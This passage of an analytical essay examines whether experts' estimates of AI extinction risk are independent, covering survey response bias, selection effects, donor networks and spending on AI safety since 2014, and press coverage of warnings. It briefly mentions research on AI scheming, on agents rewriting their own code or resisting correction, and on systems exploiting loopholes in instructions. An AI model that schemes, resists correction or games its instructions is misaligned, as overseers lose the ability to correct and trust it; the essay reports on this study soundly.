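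Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey. She suspected that other busy people would do the same, leaving a younger and keener sample. Senior people did reply less often. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to take part. But 59% of those who did gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Among people with 20 or more years in their field, the share was 48%. Mitchell also objected, correctly, that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

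Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received grants from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism. Grace says that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 reducing bias by paying respondents and then reintroduce it. That is a good answer to the charge of slanting the results, but money for a survey about extinction may be easy to find because rich donors already worry about extinction. The people AI Impacts thanks for their help include Jaan Tallinn, the Anthropic investor, and Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute published the 2023 pause letter, as well as outsiders such as the forecaster Nate Silver.

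The most serious doubt concerns the 85% of those contacted who never replied. Grace accepts that safety researchers were probably more eager to take part, but thinks there were too few of them to matter. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", about 95% of the people who started the survey finished it, and only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of superhuman machines. Even so, the median is less secure than it looks. Since 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, the median for everyone contacted would fall below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents agreed. A nine-point gap between respondents and non-respondents could easily go unnoticed. A lower median would not be very reassuring, though, because even 3% would be extraordinarily high for a technology that companies are racing to build.

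Grace's best argument is that people who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%, so campaigners cannot have produced the figure by flooding the survey. But this also makes the figure weaker evidence. Someone who "can't remember thinking about" superhuman machines has hardly any evidence of her own about them, so her 5% is probably a guess or a number she has heard somewhere. A thousand such answers would show that alarm is widespread but would add little to the case for it.

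There are signs that respondents were not simply following public alarm. Of those asked in 2023 about other people's concerns over AI, 55% attributed them largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome did not change after the open letters of spring 2023, and the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The 2023 survey added researchers who had published in four more conferences and journals, but Grace and colleagues found that they held similar opinions to the rest.

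### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, the month Coxon resigned. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports a 10% response rate from 19,874 invitations, with 1,580 people remaining after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general extinction question was 10%, twice the 2023 figure.

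This doubling makes the change look larger than it was, because people tend to answer in round numbers. In 2023, 47% of respondents gave an answer of at least 10% on that question, just short of half, so the median was 5%. In 2024, 51% did so across all three versions of the question, and the median was 10%. The mean for the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The 2026 warnings cannot have influenced survey answers given in 2024. But people who saw the new median in September 2026, alongside reports of researchers resigning, could easily have mistaken it for a reaction to the same events. According to the survey paper, the sample also probably underrepresents staff at the leading companies, which now publish less.

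Most researchers worry more about some other risk than about extinction. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals. Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about a fraud that is almost certain to happen. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a similar pattern in an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews. Most thought the biggest risks lay in how people would use AI, though 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would become a major risk to humanity within five years.

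*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in late 2025. They expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. But the study's examples of a catastrophe included losses of more than $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause. The study also used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and normally see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. This is a good way to find out what a group can agree on, but only the first-round answers are separate judgements.

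Chatbots are an extreme case of agreement without independence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. Their median estimate was 10.0%, and 90% of the estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. The models were trained on much the same text, presumably including press reports about worried researchers, so their answers are not 241 independent opinions. Their median was twice the 5% headline figure, so they were not just repeating it. A journalist or student who asks a chatbot how likely extinction is will now usually get an answer close to 10%, and may pass it on.

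### Pressure to raise or lower an estimate

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who thinks fears of extinction are exaggerated, has described how people might talk themselves into higher estimates. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he writes that he has seen people make a mild statement about the dangers of AI, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. Once they have taken a few steps in that direction, they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they said before, a tendency psychologists call commitment and consistency bias.

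Ng names nobody, so readers can't check how often this happens, and he admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess. The same bias would affect sceptics, since a professor who has told students for ten years that AI is harmless would have a lot to retract if she changed her mind.

Other pressures push estimates down. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics thought alignment was "very fringe". Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Employers add to the pressure. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed papers for unflattering implications, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher there said claims about how good AI would be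 faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. In a resignation thread reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon accused many executives and senior researchers of choosing their words in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear elsewhere.

An anonymous survey removes most of the pressure to raise or lower an estimate, because nobody knows whom to praise or mock for it. After Coxon resigned, public estimates ranged from Evan Hubinger's 10% or more to 70%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that these estimates came with very different conditions. The 70% came from Marcus Williams of OpenAI and covered three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, while Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date. In the anonymous 2024 survey, 26% of respondents gave at least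 25%, so Ng's account isn't needed to explain alarming estimates. However, the people who speak publicly seem to come mostly from the more worried part of the field.

### Agreement without copying

Members of a group can agree without copying one another if people who already share a view are more likely to join. Suppose 1,000 computer science graduates think about AI separately, and 100 of them put the risk of extinction at 20% or more. Half of those 100 and 2% of the other 900 go into AI safety. The field then has 68 recruits, of whom 50, or almost three-quarters, put the risk that high, compared with one in ten of the original graduates. A poll of only the recruits would greatly overstate the share of informed people who hold that view.

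Real polls show the same kind of contrast. In February 2026, 59 people who had signed up for a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports a similar bias in Palisade Research's interviews with company insiders. Palisade says it approached people through its own contacts, that most who agreed had something they wanted to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her too, since the company pays her.

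Selection can also make a group too calm. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone may refuse to build it, or leave, as Coxon did. The researchers AI Impacts surveys chose to advance AI and stayed, so they may well be less worried than equally knowledgeable people who chose other work.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Its author thinks that ignorance of the field explains part of the difference, but worried people are also more likely to read about safety. The result is also hard to square with Grace's finding that people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. A study that followed people over time could settle whether the worry or the knowledge comes first. If students who later join the field are already more worried than their classmates,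 worried people are selecting into it, and if their estimates rise only after they join, the cause is either persuasion or copying.

Once people join the field, they can easily copy one another's views. Transformer describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers often work with, live with and date one another, and where a few donors pay for much of the work. (Transformer discloses that the largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, is also its own main funder.) Several researchers at METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack from outside, used to work at the companies it evaluates. Readers who treat OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research as three unconnected sources overestimate how much independent evidence they have, though these ties don't make METR's report wrong.

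Transformer also quotes a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language. In both cases, the paper argues, a small group hoped or feared that it would find something, and so was prone to read too much into odd behaviour. The paper treats scheming as a serious risk and calls for better experiments for that reason.

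### How to test for independence

The simplest test of independence is to collect estimates before people talk to each other. A safety institute could ask new employees for a sealed estimate on their first day and again a year later. If the estimates moved closer together while the employees' reasons stayed the same, they had probably been copying each other. The AI Impacts surveys only partly pass this test, because respondents answer alone but by 2023 had been hearing about extinction for years.

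Identical estimates can mean different things depending on the experts' reasons, which a survey that records only the numbers cannot show. Suppose two experts both put the risk of extinction at 10%, one because she fears engineered viruses and the other because he fears losing control of AI. If each has overlooked the other's danger, and the two dangers are unrelated, the combined risk is about 19%. If both instead took their 10% from the same book chapter, the second estimate adds no information.

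Forecasts of extinction cannot be usefully scored, because nobody would be alive to score them if it happened, and survival does not refute an estimate of 10%. Forecasts of nearer events can be scored, such as one from 2023, when AI Impacts' respondents gave at least an even chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel that will make such forecasts repeatedly over three years. The institute corrected the report after an outside critic found a mistake in how it had presented a question about the panel's future collective verdict. Even when presented correctly, questions of that kind could make estimates less independent, because they reward experts for guessing what other experts think.

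Superforecasters already have a record of unusually accurate predictions about events such as elections. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, they gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100, while AI experts gave 3% and specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%. The superforecasters' record is a reason to give their figure weight, but they earned it on questions that resolved within a few years and had many precedents. They also gave their estimate before most of the advances that alarmed researchers in 2026. The study asked only about extinction, so its figures should be somewhat lower than those of AI Impacts.

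Estimates also depend on the research behind them. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, although nine seriously discussed their own limitations. He classified the papers alone, and with so few papers the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. He proposes eight principles, including independent verification, that journals, funders and companies could use to score papers. Such checks would do more to make expert opinion independent than another thousand survey responses. If a hundred researchers raise their estimates because of one experiment that nobody has repeated, a flaw in that experiment distorts all hundred estimates.

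## Where money and research effort went after the warnings

Many donors publish what they give and to whom, so grants are easier to trace than private beliefs. Funding came soon after some of the main warnings about AI. But several warnings came from organisations that already had funding from donors worried about AI, so funding and warnings each helped to produce the other.

### The 2015 grants

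When Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in July 2014, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, did almost all the paid work on AI safety. Together they spent $1.75 million that year. Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, dates the field's rapid growth from the book's publication. By his count, which AI Impacts republished, spending roughly doubled to $3.3 million in 2015 and reached perhaps $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes.

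The Future of Life Institute, then run by volunteers, held its first conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. AI researchers from universities and companies met economists, lawyers and ethicists there. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), no journalists attended, and nobody could share a speaker's remarks without permission. Publicity followed, with an open letter calling for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial. The institute's *January 2015 newsletter* (2015) lists coverage by the BBC, the *Financial Times* and WIRED, among others. On 15 January Elon Musk, who had attended the conference and signed the letter, announced a gift of $10 million for such research, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

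The institute's press release, Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015), claims that Musk gave the money because he saw how many leading researchers agreed. If so, this was a clear case of a warning leading to funding. But Musk was already an adviser to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which mentioned his role when it welcomed the gift (CSER, 2015). The letter may therefore have affected the timing and size of his donation more than his opinion of the danger.

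Nearly 300 teams applied for the money. On 1 July the institute announced 37 grants worth about $7 million. Some teams wanted to build AI that could learn people's preferences by watching them, or explain its decisions. Others studied autonomous weapons or the effects of AI on the economy, and a MIRI project looked at how to align superintelligent systems with human values. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) puts the largest grant at $1.5 million. *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain* gives the same figure for the grant to Bostrom's new policy research centre, so that was evidently the largest.

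Musk had required the institute to spread his money evenly over three years, at $2 million a year, which was not enough to fund all the good proposals. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that the extra projects would very probably have got nothing from the competition without this money. The grants seem to have brought universities into the field. By Farquhar's figures, academics spent nothing on technical AI safety in 2014 or 2015, and $1.2 million in 2016.

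These events form one full round of an alarm feedback loop. Donors supported Bostrom's institute, and Bostrom wrote a book. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that the book strongly influenced Musk. More than a fifth of the resulting grant money went to Bostrom's new centre.

Most of the other recipients, however, were not campaigners. Thomas Dietterich, who later objected to the AI Impacts survey, received a grant to study how a learning system can detect unfamiliar inputs. A warning had helped raise the money for his research, but the grant did not lead him to issue warnings of his own.

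### Cryptocurrency and a bankruptcy

Spending kept growing after 2015. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and about $40 million from effective altruists in 2019. Some of the growth had little to do with warnings. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, people who got rich when cryptocurrency prices soared in 2017 made several donations to MIRI. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency with a nominal value of $665 million, though it may have been worth far less by the time anyone could sell it.

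Money also came from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Its Future Fund gave AI safety projects about $32 million between February and August 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the field lost one of its largest donors just as the public became interested in AI.

New donors replaced only part of the lost funding. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* describes five new grantmakers that appeared in 2023. Four of them planned to give $8.5 million to $9.7 million that year, though other funders may have given some of this money anyway. Open Philanthropy gave AI safety about $46 million in 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about $30 million. Together with a smaller fund, they gave about $80 million. Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion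 in OpenAI that year, about 125 times as much.

The companies also paid for their own safety research. The same overview estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture, a smaller company, were together spending about $32 million a year on it. That figure is a guess based on the likely size of each safety team multiplied by the cost of employing its members.

### Bletchley and the British institute

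On 24 April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, which are large models such as GPT-4 that people can adapt to many uses. The sum, about $125 million, was more than the main private funders gave AI safety that year. The announcement came a month after the open letter calling for a pause and a month before the one-sentence statement on extinction.

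The government wanted such models to benefit British industry as well as to be safe. But the taskforce soon turned towards safety. In April the investor Ian Hogarth had called for slowing down the race to "God-like AI" in an essay in the *Financial Times*, and in June the government made him the taskforce's chairman. In this case, a warning probably affected what the government spent public money on more than whether it spent it.

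On 1 and 2 November 2023 Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and other governments signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The £100 million came six months before the summit, so the summit cannot have caused that spending.

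Such money can pay for work like the institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which partly supported Anthropic's claims and partly qualified them. If a funder pays mainly for this kind of work, more money need not mean more alarm, because testing can weaken a warning as well as strengthen it.

### Spending on safety in 2026

The largest increase in private money came well after the warnings of 2023. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

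These totals depend on what counts as AI safety. Coefficient Giving's own total for 2024 is $168 million, but *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives only $63.6 million for the foundation that year, probably because it used a narrower definition and a database of published grants. Comparing the overview's $46 million for 2023 with Coefficient Giving's $168 million for 2024 would greatly exaggerate the growth.

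The figures below come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, which describes many of its numbers as best guesses. Some money may appear twice, because funders also give to one another.

| Funder | Source of the money | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Mostly donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
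| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | Not stated | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |

Including the smaller funders on its list, the total is about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. AI companies can raise far more. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 brought in $81.3 billion, about 45 times the 2026 total.

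Coefficient Giving says it is spending more because powerful AI may arrive within a few years. It cites experts who now expect it sooner, rapid technical progress, AI agents that write software, and the growth of AI companies' revenue. An information cascade could affect the experts' forecasts but not the revenue figures. The foundation also expects many new donors and wants organisations to have the staff to use the new money well. It mentions no open letter or resignation, though a foundation would be unlikely to admit that alarming headlines had led it to spend more.

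The warnings of September 2026 cannot explain the growth. The funder bulletin already included a forecast of $1 billion from Coefficient Giving when jobs it listed with a deadline of 2 August were still open. The Hugging Face attack in July could have contributed to the August total, since Coefficient Giving can act fast. It recently approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, twelve days after first speaking to him. He will use the money to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. But the foundation had already more than doubled its spending in 2025, before the attack.

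The foundation's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who gave alarming estimates after Jacob Coxon resigned. Irving published research on AI safety as early as 2018, so the grant cannot be what first interested him in the danger, although a critic could say that the foundation is paying for more warnings.

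Money for work on present harms is harder to add up, because universities, governments and general-purpose foundations pay for it under many headings. The largest joint effort is Humanity AI, which ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, announced in October 2025. They pledged $500 million over five years to give people more say in how AI affects work, education, democracy and other areas. That averages $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

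The two kinds of spending also overlap. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers both model safety and AI's effects on young people. The Future of Life Institute agreed in March 2026 to help Florida train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companion apps.

### Counting the researchers

The equivalent of about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, and about 1,100 in 2025. These figures add up estimates of the safety staff at each organisation on a list compiled partly with an AI research tool. The estimates are based mainly on the organisations' websites. Technical researchers rose from about 300 to 600, and people working on policy, advocacy and similar matters from about 100 to 500.

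The fivefold rise in policy staff is probably exaggerated. Organisations that existed before 2022 employ about 250 of the 500, so the earlier count must have missed some people unless those organisations grew very quickly. The 2025 list also includes 15 people each at the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which mostly study present harms, but it leaves out many university researchers who work on safety outside dedicated organisations.

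The number of technical researchers started to climb quickly around 2020, before ChatGPT and most of the public warnings. Policy work accelerated later, around 2023, when governments began to take an interest. The European Union's AI Office, the British institute's policy staff and their American counterpart account for 85 of the 500 posts, and none of the three existed before 2023.

Funding for AI safety has lately grown faster than the field's workforce. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but very few people can advise them where to spend it. The foundation is also encouraging its grantees to pay higher salaries and buy more computing power. A grant that doubles a researcher's salary does not add a second researcher to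 issue warnings, though the higher pay may attract someone from an AI company.

### What the research is about

Two studies of published papers suggest that money for "AI safety" does not pay only for research on extinction. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines whether safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers, who study problems such as bias and accountability. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms and that a language model judged relevant, which left 6,442 papers.

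The two fields were almost the same size. Safety terms alone appeared in 2,874 papers and ethics terms alone in 2,959, while 609 papers had both. The large gap in philanthropic money did not produce a similar gap in conference papers. One reason is that universities and public grants pay for much of this research. The choice of conferences also matters, because two of the twelve specialise in ethics, while many safety researchers publish on web forums that the study left out.

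Roytburg and Miller also found that, among authors with at least two papers in the collection, 83.1% of co-authorships stayed within one field. The share was lower for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) separately, because a co-authorship between the fields lowers both fields' shares but counts only once in the total. Random pairing would have kept about half of co-authorships within one field, so safety and ethics researchers work together about a third as often as chance would predict.

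They also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety and ethics research. They conclude that contact between the fields is fragile and depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from a few authors having very many co-authors and would exist without any divide between the fields.

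The 83.1% figure may also overstate the divide, since just over half of these authors had used terms from both fields. It would help to know how often researchers in two other specialties, such as computer vision and translation, work with each other. If they also stay within their own field about 80% of the time, the divide between safety and ethics is not unusual.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, examined which dangers safety papers address. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research and found 2,666 papers. They added 117 by following references from eleven influential papers, then removed those that were off topic or useful only for one narrow application, which left 383.

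The papers were sorted into eight groups by kind of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, which can make an image classifier fail when a picture is blurred or its training data is mislabelled. Others dealt with deliberate attacks on AI systems, or with systems that people cannot monitor. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as an agent rewriting its own code or resisting correction. Only some of the papers in that group discussed extinction.

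Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search method made this result likely. They looked for papers on AI that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and engineers use "robust" for any system that copes with bad data. They acknowledge that they left out most preprints and everything on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so their figures describe only part of the field.

It is also hard to tell from a paper's subject why someone wrote it. In 2016 Dario Amodei and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discusses practical problems such as how to stop a system from finding loopholes in its instructions. A company could use that research to improve a cleaning robot, and a researcher who fears extinction could see it as a first step towards controlling a superintelligence. Donors who want to prevent extinction can therefore end up paying for research that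 improves ordinary products. The products would still be better if the donors were wrong about extinction, but critics who think AI companies are already too rich may not welcome that benefit.

### The donor network

Freethink accuses journalists of quoting warnings without mentioning who paid for them. It claims that three donors, Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, were responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk. On this view, the donors created public concern about extinction more than they responded to it.

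Coefficient Giving supplied almost three-quarters of the total in the funder bulletin for 2025, and most of that came from one couple. The people giving and seeking the money were also socially close from the start. In 2015 Open Philanthropy disclosed that one of the people deciding on its grant was a friend of a man who ran the competition. MIRI had submitted two proposals, and its director shared a house with two analysts at GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. His predecessor at MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser, was also a GiveWell analyst and still works on AI grants at Coefficient Giving.

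The two big warnings of 2023 support the charge that warnings about AI danger reinforce themselves. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, had received a huge cryptocurrency gift in 2021. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $4 million in April 2023, and the centre published its statement on extinction in May. FTX's fund had earlier given AI Impacts $250,000 towards its survey of researchers. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, also provided $5 million of the $20 million that America's National Science Foundation announced for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024.

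In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was also paying for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. A congressional office with few technical staff has good reason to accept an expert paid by someone else, but the donor then has some influence over which experts are available. That December Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies had paid for AI fellows in Congress through a scientific society. These placements don't show that the fellows changed anyone's mind. Stronger evidence would be members of Congress with funded fellows beginning to raise extinction more often than similar members without them.

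Defenders of the donors can point out that money did not buy the support of the people who made the warnings newsworthy. The Center for AI Safety could afford to publish one sentence without $4 million. Journalists reported it because Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the leading AI companies had signed it, and these signatories did not need the money. The AI Impacts survey is also weak evidence that donors bought alarm, since its median estimate of extinction risk was the same before and after FTX's grant.

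People who receive the money do not always support the donors' cause either, as Dietterich and Kasirzadeh show. Schmidt Sciences, which is on the list of safety funders, paid for much of Kasirzadeh's work on the paper that argues against treating AI safety as mainly about extinction. But two examples cannot rule out subtler effects. Researchers may choose topics they expect donors to like, and those who want to study something else may never apply.

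The bankruptcy of Bankman-Fried, one of the largest donors, in November 2022 is a rough test of the charge that alarm depended on a few donors. If it did, alarm should have weakened afterwards, but there were more warnings in 2023 than in any earlier year. This is good evidence that alarm did not depend on him alone. It is weaker evidence about the donors as a group, because Moskovitz and Tallinn kept giving and the Future of Life Institute still had money from 2021.

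Freethink advises journalists to say who funds the people they quote, which is sensible whichever side is right. Readers would need the same information about a sceptic whose employer sells AI. Knowing the source of funding would help them decide how much checking a claim needs, but it would not show whether the claim is true.

### Money first or warnings first

The release of ChatGPT makes it hard to tell whether the warnings of 2023 brought in money, because it came four months before the pause letter and five months before the British government announced its £100 million. ChatGPT could have alarmed researchers and officials separately, in which case the warnings would not have caused the funding.

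The years before ChatGPT are more informative because ChatGPT cannot have caused the rise in spending then. Estimated spending rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to about $40 million in 2019. The two estimates cover slightly different things, but such a large rise must be mostly real. Musk's gift came less than two weeks after the Puerto Rico conference, and Open Philanthropy named AI a priority that March. But AI was also improving quickly, and some donors had just become rich enough to give. *Superintelligence* also came from an institute that donors already supported.

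The later growth is even harder to attribute to public warnings. Freethink describes a change of mood after the panic of 2023, from seeing AI as a threat to seeing it as an opportunity, but Coefficient Giving still more than doubled its spending in 2025. The increase may have been a delayed response to earlier warnings, since a foundation needs time to hire staff and find projects. It would also fit donors who made up their minds years ago and follow the technology more closely than the news.

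The applications from 2015 could be used to test whether the money leads to further warnings. Some finalists narrowly missed out on funding, and others would have done so without Open Philanthropy's extra $1,186,000. The two groups must have been similar in ability and in how worried they were. If the researchers who got the money later signed more open letters and gave more alarming interviews than those who did not, the grants probably caused the difference. The institute has kept the rejected proposals confidential, so only someone with access to them could make the comparison.

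## How the press and social media carry a warning

Few people read papers on AI safety, so most of the public hears warnings from journalists or social media. Journalists and social media users pass on only some of the warnings they see, and their choices affect *r*, the average number of new warnings each warning produces.

### What makes a warning news

In 1965 the researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge tried to explain why newspapers report some foreign events and not others. They suggested that an event is more likely to be reported if it involves powerful people, is bad, has a clear meaning or is already in the news, and more likely still if several of these are true.

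A reporter cannot test a forecast that AI will cause human extinction, so she has to judge it by who is making it, and a senior scientist or company insider is a safer source than a stranger with the same argument. A forecast is also easier to report if it includes a single number, because "more than 10%" fits into a headline, while the assumptions behind it might fill a page. Conflict makes a forecast easier to tell as a story, which may be why a researcher who resigns gets more attention than one who publishes a paper and keeps his job.

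Coverage also leads to more coverage. An editor who sees a warning in three competing papers may run it for fear of missing a big story, and the next editor sees it in four. As in an information cascade, a reader who finds the warning everywhere may think many newsrooms checked it separately.

### Famous outsiders, 2014 to 2018

When existential risk from AI first became a regular news story, many of the people giving the warnings were famous for other things. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, traced public warnings from 2014 to 2018 and called the speakers "expanding experts" because they had undeniable expertise in one field but were making claims about another. He followed their influence from the press into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. In *The Social Construction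 of AI as Existential Risk*, he later named Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking as people who popularised doomsday scenarios with little or no knowledge of AI programming. Remarks by Musk and Hawking, along with Nick Bostrom's book, prompted the media excitement that the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* described in December 2014.

British newspapers often named the same few people when they covered existential risk from AI. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers, starting in 2007. When Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened in 2012, some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies. The astronomer Martin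 Rees, one of its founders, dominated the coverage for some time, and Musk's name became common from 2015. Nerlich's totals are probably too low, since her search would miss articles about extinction that didn't use the phrase "existential risk".

Nerlich's survey also includes an exception to Galanos's finding. In May 2014 *The Independent* published a warning by Hawking and three other scientists, prompted by the Hollywood film *Transcendence*. One of the three was Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. Nerlich's heading for that year mentions "warnings from Hawking and others" but doesn't name Russell. AI experts may therefore have taken part in the debate more often than headlines named them.

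Some AI researchers disliked the coverage. Oren Etzioni blamed Bostrom's book for it and ran his own survey of researchers, which he thought refuted the surveys Bostrom had used. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that the book had made an impact because of its explanation of the danger, which Etzioni had not addressed. The two sides disagreed about whether reporters should go by what most experts think or by how good an argument is. Reporters on a deadline can find out what experts think much more quickly than they can judge an argument.

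Galanos's objection is harder to make about the warnings since 2023, because Geoffrey Hinton and many others who gave them had built the technology. Critics now tend to complain that reporters listen to hardly anyone else. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites a study of thirty years of American and British coverage in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space, and industry experts did better than academics. In another study it cites, one reporter, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of 3,098 articles. With so few people involved, one scientist's change of mind can affect a large share of the coverage, as Hinton's did.

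### Counting the coverage

Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although they call the increase tenfold in their abstract.

The articles also became more alarming. Warning language tripled as a share of the language Ryazanov and colleagues measured in sentences about AI, and the share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two people each read 200 danger-related sentences from before the release and 200 from after it. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. Specific abuses such as fraud and cheating in exams explain much of this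 change, but unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled.

Most of the increase in alarming articles came from there being more articles about AI. Based on the percentages, about 50 articles a month contained language about danger before ChatGPT, and about 377 did after it. If the share of AI articles with such language had stayed at 37.7%, the later figure would still have been about 317. The later six months also included the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings.

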